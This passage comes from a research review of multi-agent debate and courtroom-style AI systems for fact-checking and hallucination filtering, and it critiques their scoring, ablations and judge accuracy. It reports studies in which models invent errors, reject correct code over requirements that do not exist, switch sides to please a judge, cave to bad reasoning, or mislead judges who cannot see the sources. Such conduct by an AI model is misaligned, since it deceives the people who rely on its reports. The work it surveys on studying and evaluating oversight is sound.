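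In the first round the defence gave itself 0.78, 0.45 and 0.62, which combine to 0.633, and the prosecutor's score was 0.550. In the second round the defence scored 0.730 and the prosecutor 0.550. The two sides' total rose by 0.097, from 1.183 to 1.280. PROClaim ends a debate when the change is below 0.05, so there was a third round, after which the presiding judge ended the debate. The defence, which was arguing for the false claim, gave itself the higher score in both of the first two rounds. The scores may show when the advocates are running out of new arguments, but they don't show which side is right.

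A critic, again DeepSeek-R1, also grades both sides and advises them on what to do next. It told the defence to look for high troponin in other severe infections and to question the statistics of the autopsy studies. It told the prosecutor to connect the autopsy findings with data on hospital patients. The critic therefore improves the case for a false claim as well as the case against it.

### The same trial with the sides swapped

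PROClaim then resets the record to the 21 abstracts it first admitted and holds a shorter trial in which the advocates switch sides. If one advocate argues better than the other, each side gets a turn with it. The new searches can also find documents that the first trial missed.

In the first trial, GPT-5-mini had argued that autopsy findings did not consistently show damage from the virus. It now called autopsy studies "incontrovertible" proof of that damage. Another model compared the two performances and gave GPT-5-mini 9 out of 10 for consistency and DeepSeek-V3.2 8 out of 10. It found differences in emphasis but no direct contradictions.

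This mark affects PROClaim's confidence in its verdict, but it is unclear what the judges should learn from it. A model that can argue skilfully for either side will get a high mark whether the claim is true or false.

### Three judges and a confidence score

DeepSeek-R1, Hermes-3-405B and Qwen3-235B are the final judges. They read the arguments, the evidence, the critic's grades, the self-critique scores and the results of the swap. Each gives marks out of ten for things such as the strength of the evidence, then votes that the claim is supported, not supported or inconclusive. If all three vote differently, DeepSeek-R1's vote decides.

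In the heart case, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B voted "not supported" and Hermes-3-405B voted "supported", so PROClaim correctly ruled the claim false. Hermes-3-405B's vote contradicted its earlier testimony as the expert witness, which was that the evidence went against the claim. No judge uses the same model as an advocate, but all three judges' models had already played another role in the trial.

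PROClaim calculates its confidence from the vote and the judges' marks:

base confidence = 0.8 × winning share of the vote + 0.3 × judge quality

It adds 0.10 if the consistency mark is at least 7 out of 10 and subtracts 0.05 if the mark is below 5. The winning advocate's self-critique can then add up to 0.30 or subtract up to 0.15. Any total above 1 counts as 1.

With two votes out of three, the first term is 0.8 × 0.667, or 0.533. The published marks for evidence and argument average about 7.2 out of 10, which adds roughly 0.215 and brings the base to about 0.75. The average consistency mark of 8.5 adds 0.10. PROClaim reported a confidence of 0.902, so the remaining 0.05 (approximately) presumably came from the winner's assessment of its own case.

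PROClaim's formula can give a divided panel a very high confidence score, although Chowdhury and colleagues say it cannot. A two-to-one vote with perfect marks and the largest adjustments adds up to 1.233, which PROClaim would report as complete certainty. The scores are probably too high in general. Chowdhury and colleagues chose the weight of 0.8 using 118 results, of which 95.8% were correct, with an average confidence of about 94%, but they report an accuracy of 81.7% for PROClaim as a whole.

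### What each part adds

That accuracy comes from 120 Check-COVID claims. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time, and separately tested a plain debate with two advocates, one judge and two rounds. Kappa, in the last column, measures how much the judges agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

| Version | Accuracy | Loss (points) | Documents per claim | Kappa |
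|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PROClaim | 81.7% | – | 67.5 | 0.468 |
| No fresh retrieval during debate | 74.2% | 7.5 | 37.5 | 0.599 |
| No second trial with roles swapped | 77.5% | 4.2 | 54.0 | 0.513 |
| One judge instead of three | 78.3% | 3.3 | 68.8 | – |
| No self-critique | 80.8% | 0.8 | 81.5 | 0.591 |
| Plain debate | 71.7% | 10.0 | 12.1 | – |

These differences are less certain than they look. Each claim counts for 0.8 points, so self-critique changed the result by one claim and role swapping by five. The 81.7% comes from a majority vote over three runs of the full system, which individually scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. Two runs of the same system can therefore differ by 16 points, more than twice the loss from removing retrieval. The ten-point lead over plain debate also reflects the full system reading many more documents, since plain debate had only about 12 per claim.

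Without fresh retrieval, the judges agreed with each other more but were right less often, probably because they had only about half as many documents. If the first search happens to favour the wrong answer, all three judges read the same one-sided evidence and have little reason to disagree. Chowdhury and colleagues call this an "epistemic bubble". New searches can bring in contrary findings, which some judges will take more seriously than others.

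The lack of fresh searches may not account for the whole loss of accuracy, though, because the version without them was also limited to three rounds per trial instead of ten. Nor is a rise in agreement a warning sign in itself, since removing self-critique raised agreement almost as much with hardly any loss of accuracy.

Ji's experiment gives a better idea of what happens when agents keep arguing over the same evidence. A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all GPT-5.5, argued for two rounds. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from the first-round arguments, and the median difference was 0.068. PROClaim compares documents with the same embedding model Ji used, and rejects any that score below 0.2 on a similar measure.

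Since the agents added little new information, the main effect was to change how strict the panel was. In one test on AI-written answers based on source documents, the panel caught 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported answers than a single smaller model, but recognised 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. Some of that difference may come from the change of model.

### One of the advocates does better alone

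Chowdhury and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini, one of the two advocates in PROClaim, about 19 retrieved documents and asked it for a verdict in a single call. It scored 85.8%, getting five more of the 120 claims right than the full trial did. DeepSeek-V3.2, the other advocate, scored 80.0% in the same test. The five-claim gap could be chance, so the trial may not have made things worse. But the trial used about 211,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per claim, and the experiment gives no reason to think that it improved on a single call to GPT-5-mini.

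Chowdhury and colleagues reply that a single answer leaves no record of the opposing case or of how the model weighed the evidence. A debate does leave this record, which helps anyone who has to review the decision and has time to read it. They also say that the self-critique scores vary more in debates that end in a wrong verdict, which could serve as a warning. They illustrate this with a sample of debates, but a warning system would need a threshold and a known rate of false alarms.

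They also reply that GPT-5-mini's verdicts must depend on how the task is framed, because it argued for both sides in the heart case. But PROClaim had told it to argue for both sides, and a barrister can do that and still have a reliable private opinion. Testing the objection would require asking GPT-5-mini for its own verdict, with the question worded in several ways, and seeing whether the answer changed.

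Finally, they point to an "oracle" accuracy of 95.8%, which they describe as a ceiling that PROClaim could reach. The oracle picks the correct verdict whenever at least one of the three runs produced it, which requires already knowing the answer. The measure also inflates the score of any system whose verdicts vary from run to run. Three coin tosses per claim would include at least one correct verdict 87.5% of the time. PROClaim's majority vote, which doesn't require knowing the answers, is right 81.7% of the time.

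### When the judges cannot decide

If the panel's verdict is "inconclusive", PROClaim records the claim as supported. Chowdhury and colleagues compare this to the presumption of innocence, in that the prosecutor has to prove the claim false. But courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong, and a chatbot's statement has no comparable right to protection. In civil cases, where the name "Plaintiff" comes from, the side making a claim normally has to prove it.

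Counting an inconclusive verdict as support suited this test because Chowdhury and colleagues used only claims that the scientific evidence either supported or refuted, so PROClaim never had to handle a claim with no evidence. The judges were also too quick to reject claims or abstain. Hermes-3-405B often abstained on true claims, and the rule partly corrects for this.

The same rule would cause trouble in a hallucination filter, because "inconclusive" and "not supported" can describe almost the same evidence but have opposite effects. For example, the Crown Prosecution Service cited an invented case, *Vlad v Romania*. A prosecutor agent would search for it and find no record of it, but would probably not find a document saying that the case does not exist either. If the judges called this "inconclusive", the invented case would stay in, but if they called it "not supported", PROClaim would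 treat it as refuted and remove it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a panel rules on 1,000 claims as follows:

| | Supported | Inconclusive | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 810 | 70 | 20 | 900 |
| False claims | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

Keeping inconclusive claims results in 40 false acceptances and 20 false rejections, and 4.3% of the surviving claims are false. Removing them cuts false acceptances to 10 but raises false rejections to 90, and 1.2% of the surviving claims are false. Keeping them is more accurate overall, 94% against 90%, even though it accepts four times as many false claims. Sending the inconclusive claims to a person would avoid most errors of both kinds, but that person would have 100 claims to check.

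Ji puts the burden of proof on the other side and counts a claim as unsupported when there is not enough information. The best of several rewritten prompts told the skeptic to apply this rule consistently instead of abstaining, and to accept a fair paraphrase as support. On 120 test claims, this prompt corrected seven errors, all on claims where the panel had previously abstained, and introduced none. Ji regards the result as exploratory because repeated runs with the original prompt varied by about four claims.

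The burden of proof can also depend on what the system is about to do. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) uses a debate to check which of 41 types of clause a commercial contract contains. The system can add a clause to its list only if the agents agree on it and a separate verifier finds it in the contract. It cannot delete a clause that the verifier has found.

On 120 contracts, the debate reduced the number of absent clauses that the system reported as present from 524 to 287, or from 15.4% to 8.4% of all absent clauses. The share of real clauses that the system missed also fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%, so it had not simply become stricter about reporting clauses. But the number of real clauses whose content it got wrong hardly changed, going from 642 to 641.

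Yadav and Gurugubelli think this is because the skeptic runs on the same model as the original extraction. It can detect that a clause is missing from the contract, but it has the same assumptions about what such a clause usually says. They tested the system in only one run. They also did not test the verifier without the debate, so the second search of the contract may explain much of the improvement.

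### Arguing about the search

PROClaim instructs its advocates to cite their evidence. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system for labour law, lets its advocates search only a fixed collection of documents, so they cannot bring in outside sources. They could still misdescribe a document in the collection, and if the collection lacks the right document, neither side can retrieve it.

*Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore has agents debate the search itself. One agent argues that the current queries have found enough. A challenger proposes dropping some or adding new ones, and a judge chooses between the two. The debate ends after three rounds, or sooner if the queries stop changing.

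The second debate is about the answer. One advocate starts from the retrieved documents and the other from the model's memory, so that they do not both copy the same mistake from a document. In one example, the question was whom Fez marries in the sitcom *That '70s Show*. The advocate with the documents answered Nina, a girlfriend, although according to one document he marries Laurie Forman. The other answered Jackie Burkhart from memory. In the second round, both turned to the passage about Laurie Forman, and the challenger changed its answer to her.

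Hu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 500 questions from each of six collections. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for two of the collections. Questions in 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from several documents, while those in TriviaQA usually need only one.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no debate | 14.8% | 60.8% |
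| Debate about the search only | 16.0% | 57.2% |
| Debate about the answer only | 26.0% | 60.4% |
| Both debates | 28.8% | 60.8% |

Most of the gain on the harder questions came from the debate about the answer. The debate about the search had little effect, perhaps because it rarely changed much. It ended with an average of 1.17 queries per question. Used alone, it made results on TriviaQA worse. Hu and colleagues attribute this to "problem drift", in which the agents overcomplicate a simple question.

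For 338 of the 500 harder questions, the retrieved documents did not contain the correct answer. Debating the answer raised accuracy on these questions from 7.1% to 19.2%, presumably by drawing on the model's memory or reasoning. This helps a system that answers questions, but a filter that requires support from sources would still have to remove many of these correct answers.

### Checking the law with a solver

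A judge can also make a mistake in applying a rule to evidence that nobody disputes. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, give this step to a solver, a conventional program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Their system, LexGuard, deals with Chinese criminal law. Language models first translate each statute into conditions:

article applies and clause applies → permitted range of sentences

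The prosecutor and defence agents read the case separately. Each lists the facts it considers relevant, such as what the suspect did, intended and caused, and links each fact to the passage that supports it. They also propose statutes that might apply and debate those that are easily confused, such as theft and fraud. The solver then checks which statutes fit the facts.

For example, a simplified statute might allow up to 36 months in prison for intentionally causing a minor injury and between 36 and 120 months for a serious one. If the prosecutor records the injury as serious and the defence records it as minor, the solver reports that the two records contradict each other. LexGuard then rechecks the case text to settle how serious the injury was. If it finds that the injury was serious, the solver allows only the higher range, however well the defence argues.

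Chen and colleagues compared LexGuard with GPT-5.2, the model it runs on, in predicting which specific provisions a court had applied. Of the provisions LexGuard listed, 81.0% were correct, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.2 alone. But LexGuard also struck out some correct provisions, so it found only 77.1% of those the court had applied, compared with 81.1% for GPT-5.2.

They also removed parts of LexGuard and compared the results using F1, a score that combines those two percentages. The full system scored 79.0 and the model alone scored 69.9. Without the solver, the system with its advocates scored 61.0, which was worse than the model alone. It scored 67.5 without the debate over similar statutes and 69.6 without the separate prosecutor and defence agents. The solver was the most important part, but it was not enough without the arguments.

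The solver cannot check whether the facts it receives are correct. If both agents misread a minor injury as serious, it will approve the wrong range of sentences, and the result will look rigorous. LexGuard was also easy to mislead. When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant or manipulative text to a case, such as an invented legal authority, LexGuard changed about half of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2 alone. LexGuard covers only statutes, not case law, so it could not have checked whether English courts still follow *Pilecki*.

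## What being assigned a side does to the prosecutor and the defence

In the heart case, GPT-5-mini reversed its position on the autopsy studies when PROClaim swapped the roles, because its instructions had changed. Many courtroom systems assign sides like this. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) instructs one agent always to argue "yes" and the other always to argue "no", and both prompts include the line "Do not fabricate facts."

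Assigning sides guarantees opposition, but it also means that one advocate is always arguing for something false. A prosecutor that may not concede a true claim has to exaggerate small weaknesses or make some up.

Designers can instead let an agent choose its side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) do this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where a critic reads a proposed answer and declares whether it agrees. For programming problems, they warn the critic in its prompt that it loses if it disagrees with an answer that the judge finds correct.

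A compromise is to keep the roles but let an advocate decline to argue. The defence lawyer in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) can answer "No Objection" if the facts offer no grounds for a defence. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for answering questions about financial documents, does not require its prosecutor to make any attacks. The prosecutor grades the severity of each attack it makes as low, medium or high, and only a high grade triggers a rebuttal.

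Some prompts give an agent instructions that can conflict. The devil's advocate in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) must find the weak point that "every solution" supposedly has, and must not make up mathematical errors. If the solution is correct, the agent may be unable to do both.

### Arguing against a belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested how models argue for positions they do not hold. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions of morals or opinion, five times each. One question was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief, then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same.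 The models debated in pairs, with three turns each of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

In some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side after reading a description of the judge that they had written to clash with the model's belief. All four models often switched to the side that such a judge would favour, but they rarely switched without a description. The prompt had told them to convince the judge, so switching was a sensible way to follow instructions. But when an advocate knows the judge's leanings, its choice of side is poor evidence of what it believes, so a system that lets advocates choose should not reveal those leanings.

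All four models won more often when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the 2018 conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation would be that the judge favoured the same positions as the debaters, so the side they believed in won more often even when the arguments were equally good. The judge picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of simultaneous debates on average, regardless of which model argued for it, which suggests that it already favoured certain positions. The four debaters also tended to settle the same kinds of moral conflict in the same way. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure whether the judge got closer to the truth.

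This limits what swapping sides can do. PROClaim's second trial gives each side a turn with the stronger advocate. The difference between advocates can be large, as when o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80% of their simultaneous debates. But if both advocates hold the same belief, each may argue better when assigned the side that matches it, which would favour that side in both trials. This helps when the belief is true, but if it is a common misconception, the second trial may repeat the first trial's mistake.

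Carro and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare each debating model's arguments for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The debating models also attacked their opponents more when arguing against their beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they did not test this. A system that scores arguments on quality, as PROClaim does, may therefore reward a side that the model arguing it does not believe.

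### Who speaks last

In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees what the first has just said and has the last word. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so if the order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145. It won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings.

Speaking order may not fully explain why second speakers won. The first speaker always chose its side, and the second had to take the opposite one. First speakers often abandoned their beliefs to please the judge in the description, which would often have left the second speaker with the side that the models believed. But the real judge had instructions to be objective and did not play the character in the description, so second speakers may have won partly because they had the side that this judge already favoured. Having each model open half the debates does not remove the problem,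 because the model that opened still chose its side.

A simple precaution is to have both advocates write at the same time in each round, without seeing each other's latest argument. The judge can then read the arguments in both orders, as it did in Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates. However, neither advocate can answer the other's final argument. If the advocates have to take turns, the system's builder should expect more false rejections when the prosecutor speaks last and more false acceptances when the defence does.

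### Inventing an objection

*Hallucinated scepticism* (Guttenbeil, 2026) describes a legal practitioner's experience of giving AI strong documents and asking it to tear them apart. Guttenbeil reports that almost every time, the AI "does not find the weak points; it manufactures them." This is one person's experience, but several experiments have measured similar behaviour.

The most direct evidence that instructions can make a model report unsupported errors comes from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026), in which six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages. When the prompt overstated the number of errors by two, the four GPT and Claude models reported exactly the stated number 93–100% of the time. The two Gemini models never did. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when given a neutral prompt. When told there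 were six, it reported the same one and added five unsupported ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Saying only that a passage contained errors had much less effect. Two models reported about 0.6 more errors per passage, and the other four showed no clear change. A prosecutor's prompt should therefore not ask for a specific number of objections.

Models also find imaginary faults when nobody tells them to attack. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models a specification for computer hardware and code written for it, and asked whether the code was correct. Each of the 114 designs had a correct version and a faulty one. Altogether, the models rejected 24% of the correct versions (325 of 1,368) and accepted 4% of the faulty ones (59 of 1,368). Some rejections cited requirements that were not in the specification. The best model, Claude Haiku 5.5, rejected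 1.8% of the correct versions, while GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%.

Part of the trouble is that the model decides before it reasons. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason afterwards. Asking GPT-4.1 to check the code step by step and give its reason before its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%. Asking three models to check step by step but still give the verdict first made them slightly less accurate on average. A prosecutor with an assigned side is an extreme case, because it has its verdict before it has read anything.

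Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that asking a model to explain its verdict on a program, or to fix any fault as well, could make it reject correct programs more often. In one test, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to explain and fix any fault. Across five models, nearly half of the mistaken rejections rested on a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without a testable example.

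An agent that is free to agree may invent fewer objections, but it also accepts more wrong answers. According to figures from Elasky and colleagues, their critics objected to 1% to 3% of correct answers to logic puzzles and 4% to 16% of correct answers to programming problems. But they agreed with 22% to 53% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the task. An assigned prosecutor would have objected to all of these wrong answers, although not necessarily for the right reason.

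A critic does not always drop an invented objection after a rebuttal. In one of Elasky and colleagues' examples, a critic worked through a correct program by hand and got the wrong result because it left out a step. The other agent pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty calculation.

Some apparent inventions are real faults that the experimenters had not listed. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by AI judges. None was clearly a false alarm, and in 22 cases the judge had found a different error. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examines 100 criticisms of scientific papers that a debate system produced, none of which matched anything on the reference list. The researchers themselves judged 67% valid or plausible and 13% plainly wrong, some of them citing numbers that were not in the paper. Mahmud's figures are less open to this doubt,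 because simulations had confirmed which versions worked.

### Giving in

The opposite fault is to concede too easily. If the defence abandons a true claim, the judge may remove it without seeing the arguments for it.

Models with no assigned side often abandon a correct judgement when other models disagree. In *SLMJury* (2026), groups of three small models discussed whether an answer was correct. When they disagreed at the start, the one that was right gave way to the others' bad reasoning in 35–40% of cases. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes much of this deference to training that rewards models for being helpful and penalises confrontation.

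When an agent gives in, its internal reasoning may not have changed. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested agents on two-step questions, such as identifying a country and then naming its capital, while other agents followed a script and all gave the same wrong answer. Agents that went along with the wrong answer still had the original first step, such as the right country, in their internal activity. A judge who reads only the transcript would see the agreement but not this internal activity.

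An advocate assigned to the truth seems much less likely to concede than one assigned to a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which models tried to persuade people of true or false claims. Models arguing for a falsehood conceded in 8.0% of conversations, while models arguing for the truth conceded in one of 1,467. This is a point in favour of assigning sides, although a skilled prosecutor agent might apply more pressure than an ordinary user.

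It also shows that a concession can be useful, because in those conversations a model was more than 100 times as likely to concede when its claim was false as when it was true. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they were "not allowed to concede", which keeps the debate going but deprives the judge of this evidence. A filter could let advocates concede and have the judge check the concession against the sources before acting on it.

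### Judging a claim and its opposite

In *CSMAD*, Gupta, Verma and colleagues (2026) at Amazon argue against preset roles altogether. They wanted to remove false statements from AI-written product information, and they think forcing an agent to defend a falsehood exposes the judge to misleading arguments. CSMAD instead gives two agents opposing statements and asks each whether its own statement is true.

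For the claim "Chairs with cotton seats are durable", a model writes a plain negation and a more natural opposite, such as "Chairs with cotton seats wear and tear fast." A small language model checks whether the natural version contradicts the claim. If it does not, CSMAD uses the negation. One agent then assesses the claim and the other its opposite.

If one agent accepts its statement and the other rejects its own, they have reached a consistent answer. If both accept or both reject, each reads the other's reasoning and reconsiders, for up to two rounds. A judge can then use both sets of reasons to rule on the original claim.

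Gupta and colleagues tested CSMAD on BoolQ, yes-or-no questions that they turned into statements, and SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims. CFMAD is an earlier debate method that also assigns its agents positions.

| Method | BoolQ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | SciFact, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciFact, Qwen3-8B |
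|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSMAD | 84.3 | 75.2 | 77.6 | 64.7 |
| CFMAD | 82.3 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Cooperative debate | 80.5 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 59.4 |
| Adversarial debate | 78.9 | 66.3 | 73.8 | 58.8 |

CSMAD scored highest in every column and used fewer tokens, about 2,200 per product claim compared with about 3,600 for adversarial debate. Of the 5,481 product claims, 23% were false, and CSMAD also caught more of these. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its recall was 12.7 points above that of a single model reviewing its own answer, while adversarial debate's was 5.4 points above.

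These results are weaker evidence against preset roles than Gupta and colleagues suggest. CFMAD, which has preset roles, was the best of the older methods in three of the four columns. The wording of the opposite statement also mattered a great deal. When CSMAD used only plain negations, its score on BoolQ with Claude fell from 84.3 to 79.2, about the same as adversarial debate, even though neither agent had to defend anything. To isolate the effect of the roles, Gupta and colleagues would have had to give the same pairs of statements to agents with assigned sides.

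CSMAD also has trouble with statements that contradict each other but are both false. For example, "the chair is durable" and "the chair wears out quickly" are both false of a chair that lasts a moderate time. Two agents that reject both statements would be right, but CSMAD treats their answers as inconclusive and asks them to reconsider. It also has no verdict for a claim that may be true but that the sources do not support.

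### Asking for the exact passage

A judge can separate many sound objections from invented ones by asking for a quotation from the source. Suppose an AI summary states, "Visits to the museum rose 12% in 2025 because of free evening opening," and the only relevant passage in the museum's annual report reads, "The museum received 459,200 visits in 2025, up from 410,000 in 2024. Free evening opening began in March 2025."

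The prosecutor objects that the report does not give free evenings as the cause, and that the totals can't be compared because the 2025 total includes school groups and the 2024 total does not. Both objections sound careful, and a defence that gives in easily might abandon the whole sentence.

The judge asks for the exact passage behind each disputed point. The prosecutor claims that the report counts school groups differently in the two years but has no passage to support this, so the judge dismisses the objection. No single passage could prove that the report leaves out the cause, so the judge asks the defence to quote a passage that states it. The defence can offer only the sentence about March 2025, which gives a date but no cause. The judge keeps "Visits to the museum rose 12% in 2025" and strikes out the rest.

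The judge still has to think about what a quotation proves. The 12% figure appears nowhere in the report, so a rule requiring the same wording would reject it, even though dividing 49,200 by 410,000 confirms it. The museum might also have changed how it counts school groups without mentioning it in the report, in which case the prosecutor would need another document.

Some systems give this check to a separate agent. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), one agent reviews proposed mathematical conjectures, and an agent from a different model family checks each serious objection. If the objection cites a published result, the second agent has to open the source and confirm that the result is cited correctly. It then rules that the objection stands, is less serious than stated, is mistaken, or cannot be assessed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues,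 2026) describes a reviewer of scientific papers that reads the cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to check numbers.

Running the software can replace the passage as a check on claims about how software behaves. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the finding, all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist.

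## Whether hearing a debate makes the judge more accurate

A debate gives the judge arguments to consider as well as the claim itself, but some of those arguments support the wrong side. Since 2022, researchers have measured the net effect by comparing judges' verdicts after a debate with verdicts they reached alone or after consultancy, in which they hear from a single adviser. Some judges were much more accurate after a debate, and others were less accurate. What the judge could see or already knew seems to explain much of the difference.

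### Debating a text the judge has not read

Several early experiments used hard comprehension questions about long passages. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate, according to a review of the evidence by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about passages that they could read and the judge could not. Judges were right more often after these debates than after consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, with no opponent to point this out.

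*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. The debaters could quote the passage, and a tool confirmed to the judge that the quotations were genuine. AI judges who read a debate answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% for those who did not. Human judges answered 88% correctly with a debate and 60% without one.

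The gains are large partly because the judges started with so little. Khan and colleagues also limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. Without the quotation tool, an advocate for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not find out. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) warns of the same danger in debates about images the judge cannot see, where a fluent model can mislead the judge by describing things that are not there. In both cases the advocate is hallucinating, so a filter that keeps the sources from its judge needs some automatic check on what the advocates quote.

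The results were weaker when the judge could see everything the debaters could. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate still beat consultancy. But when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat direct judging, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models' training is closer to answering questions than to weighing up debates.

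### People who begin with a wrong belief

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had no strong opinions about the questions, but someone checking an AI's statements about vaccines may well have some. In an earlier experiment that Carro and colleagues built on, people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with GPT-4o playing both the debaters and the consultants. Debate improved the judges' accuracy by 4–10% compared with consultancy. On COVID-19, the advantage was 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% among sceptics, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

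AI models also judged the same debates. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as the human judges (70.1%). It reached 78.5% when its prompt included a human judge's age, politics and beliefs and the debaters also knew these details. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did 19 points better after debate than after consultancy. But these figures do not show whether the judges did better than they would have without any arguments.

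Carro and colleagues therefore asked each judge for an answer both before and after the arguments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, covering ten developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, on American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government limited an existing market in supersonic flight, and the false one was that it concentrated on exploratory research.

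Each of the 507 participants took part in only one condition. In each condition, about half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns of up to 100 words each, without knowing what the judge believed.

The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. These percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right at first and 53 at the end. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance, while the judges became more confident.

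The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is modest. Someone tossing a coin would get 53 or more out of 92 right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, so any judges who guessed both before and after the debate would have moved the average up towards 50% without learning anything. In groups this small, chance could also produce the nine-point gap between the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups. Debate did correct more false beliefs than it created, but a filter that relied on one of these judges would still get about four claims in ten wrong, at least on claims as unfamiliar as these.

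Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. After the debate on 1970s policy, for instance, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate. The result was similar for people who answered about the debated statement itself, so the benefit may carry over to related claims. But the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so there may be no benefit.

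The judges' confidence was more useful. Among people who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, 61.3% of verdicts were correct, rising to 75.0% when the judge reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, so a filter that used these alone would leave nearly three-quarters of claims to be checked another way.

### The same debates before AI judges

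Carro and colleagues gave the debates to AI judges that score lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. In one version, the judges answered before and after the debate. In another, the prompt first assigned each judge a general belief about the topic, which was true in half the runs and false in the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the five commercial models.

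| Judge | No assigned belief, before | After debate | Assigned belief, before | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 appears to have got worse, but the change was not quite significant (p = .068). Consultancy did lower its accuracy significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The three small open models all did worse after a debate. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than random guessing.

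Most of the facts were probably in these models' training data, as Carro and colleagues point out. A debate can do little to improve a judge that is already right nine times in ten, and a well-argued case for the false statement can make it abandon a correct answer. The human judges knew little about the topics, so the debate gave them new information. This would also explain why the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment gained so much, since they had no access to the hidden passage.

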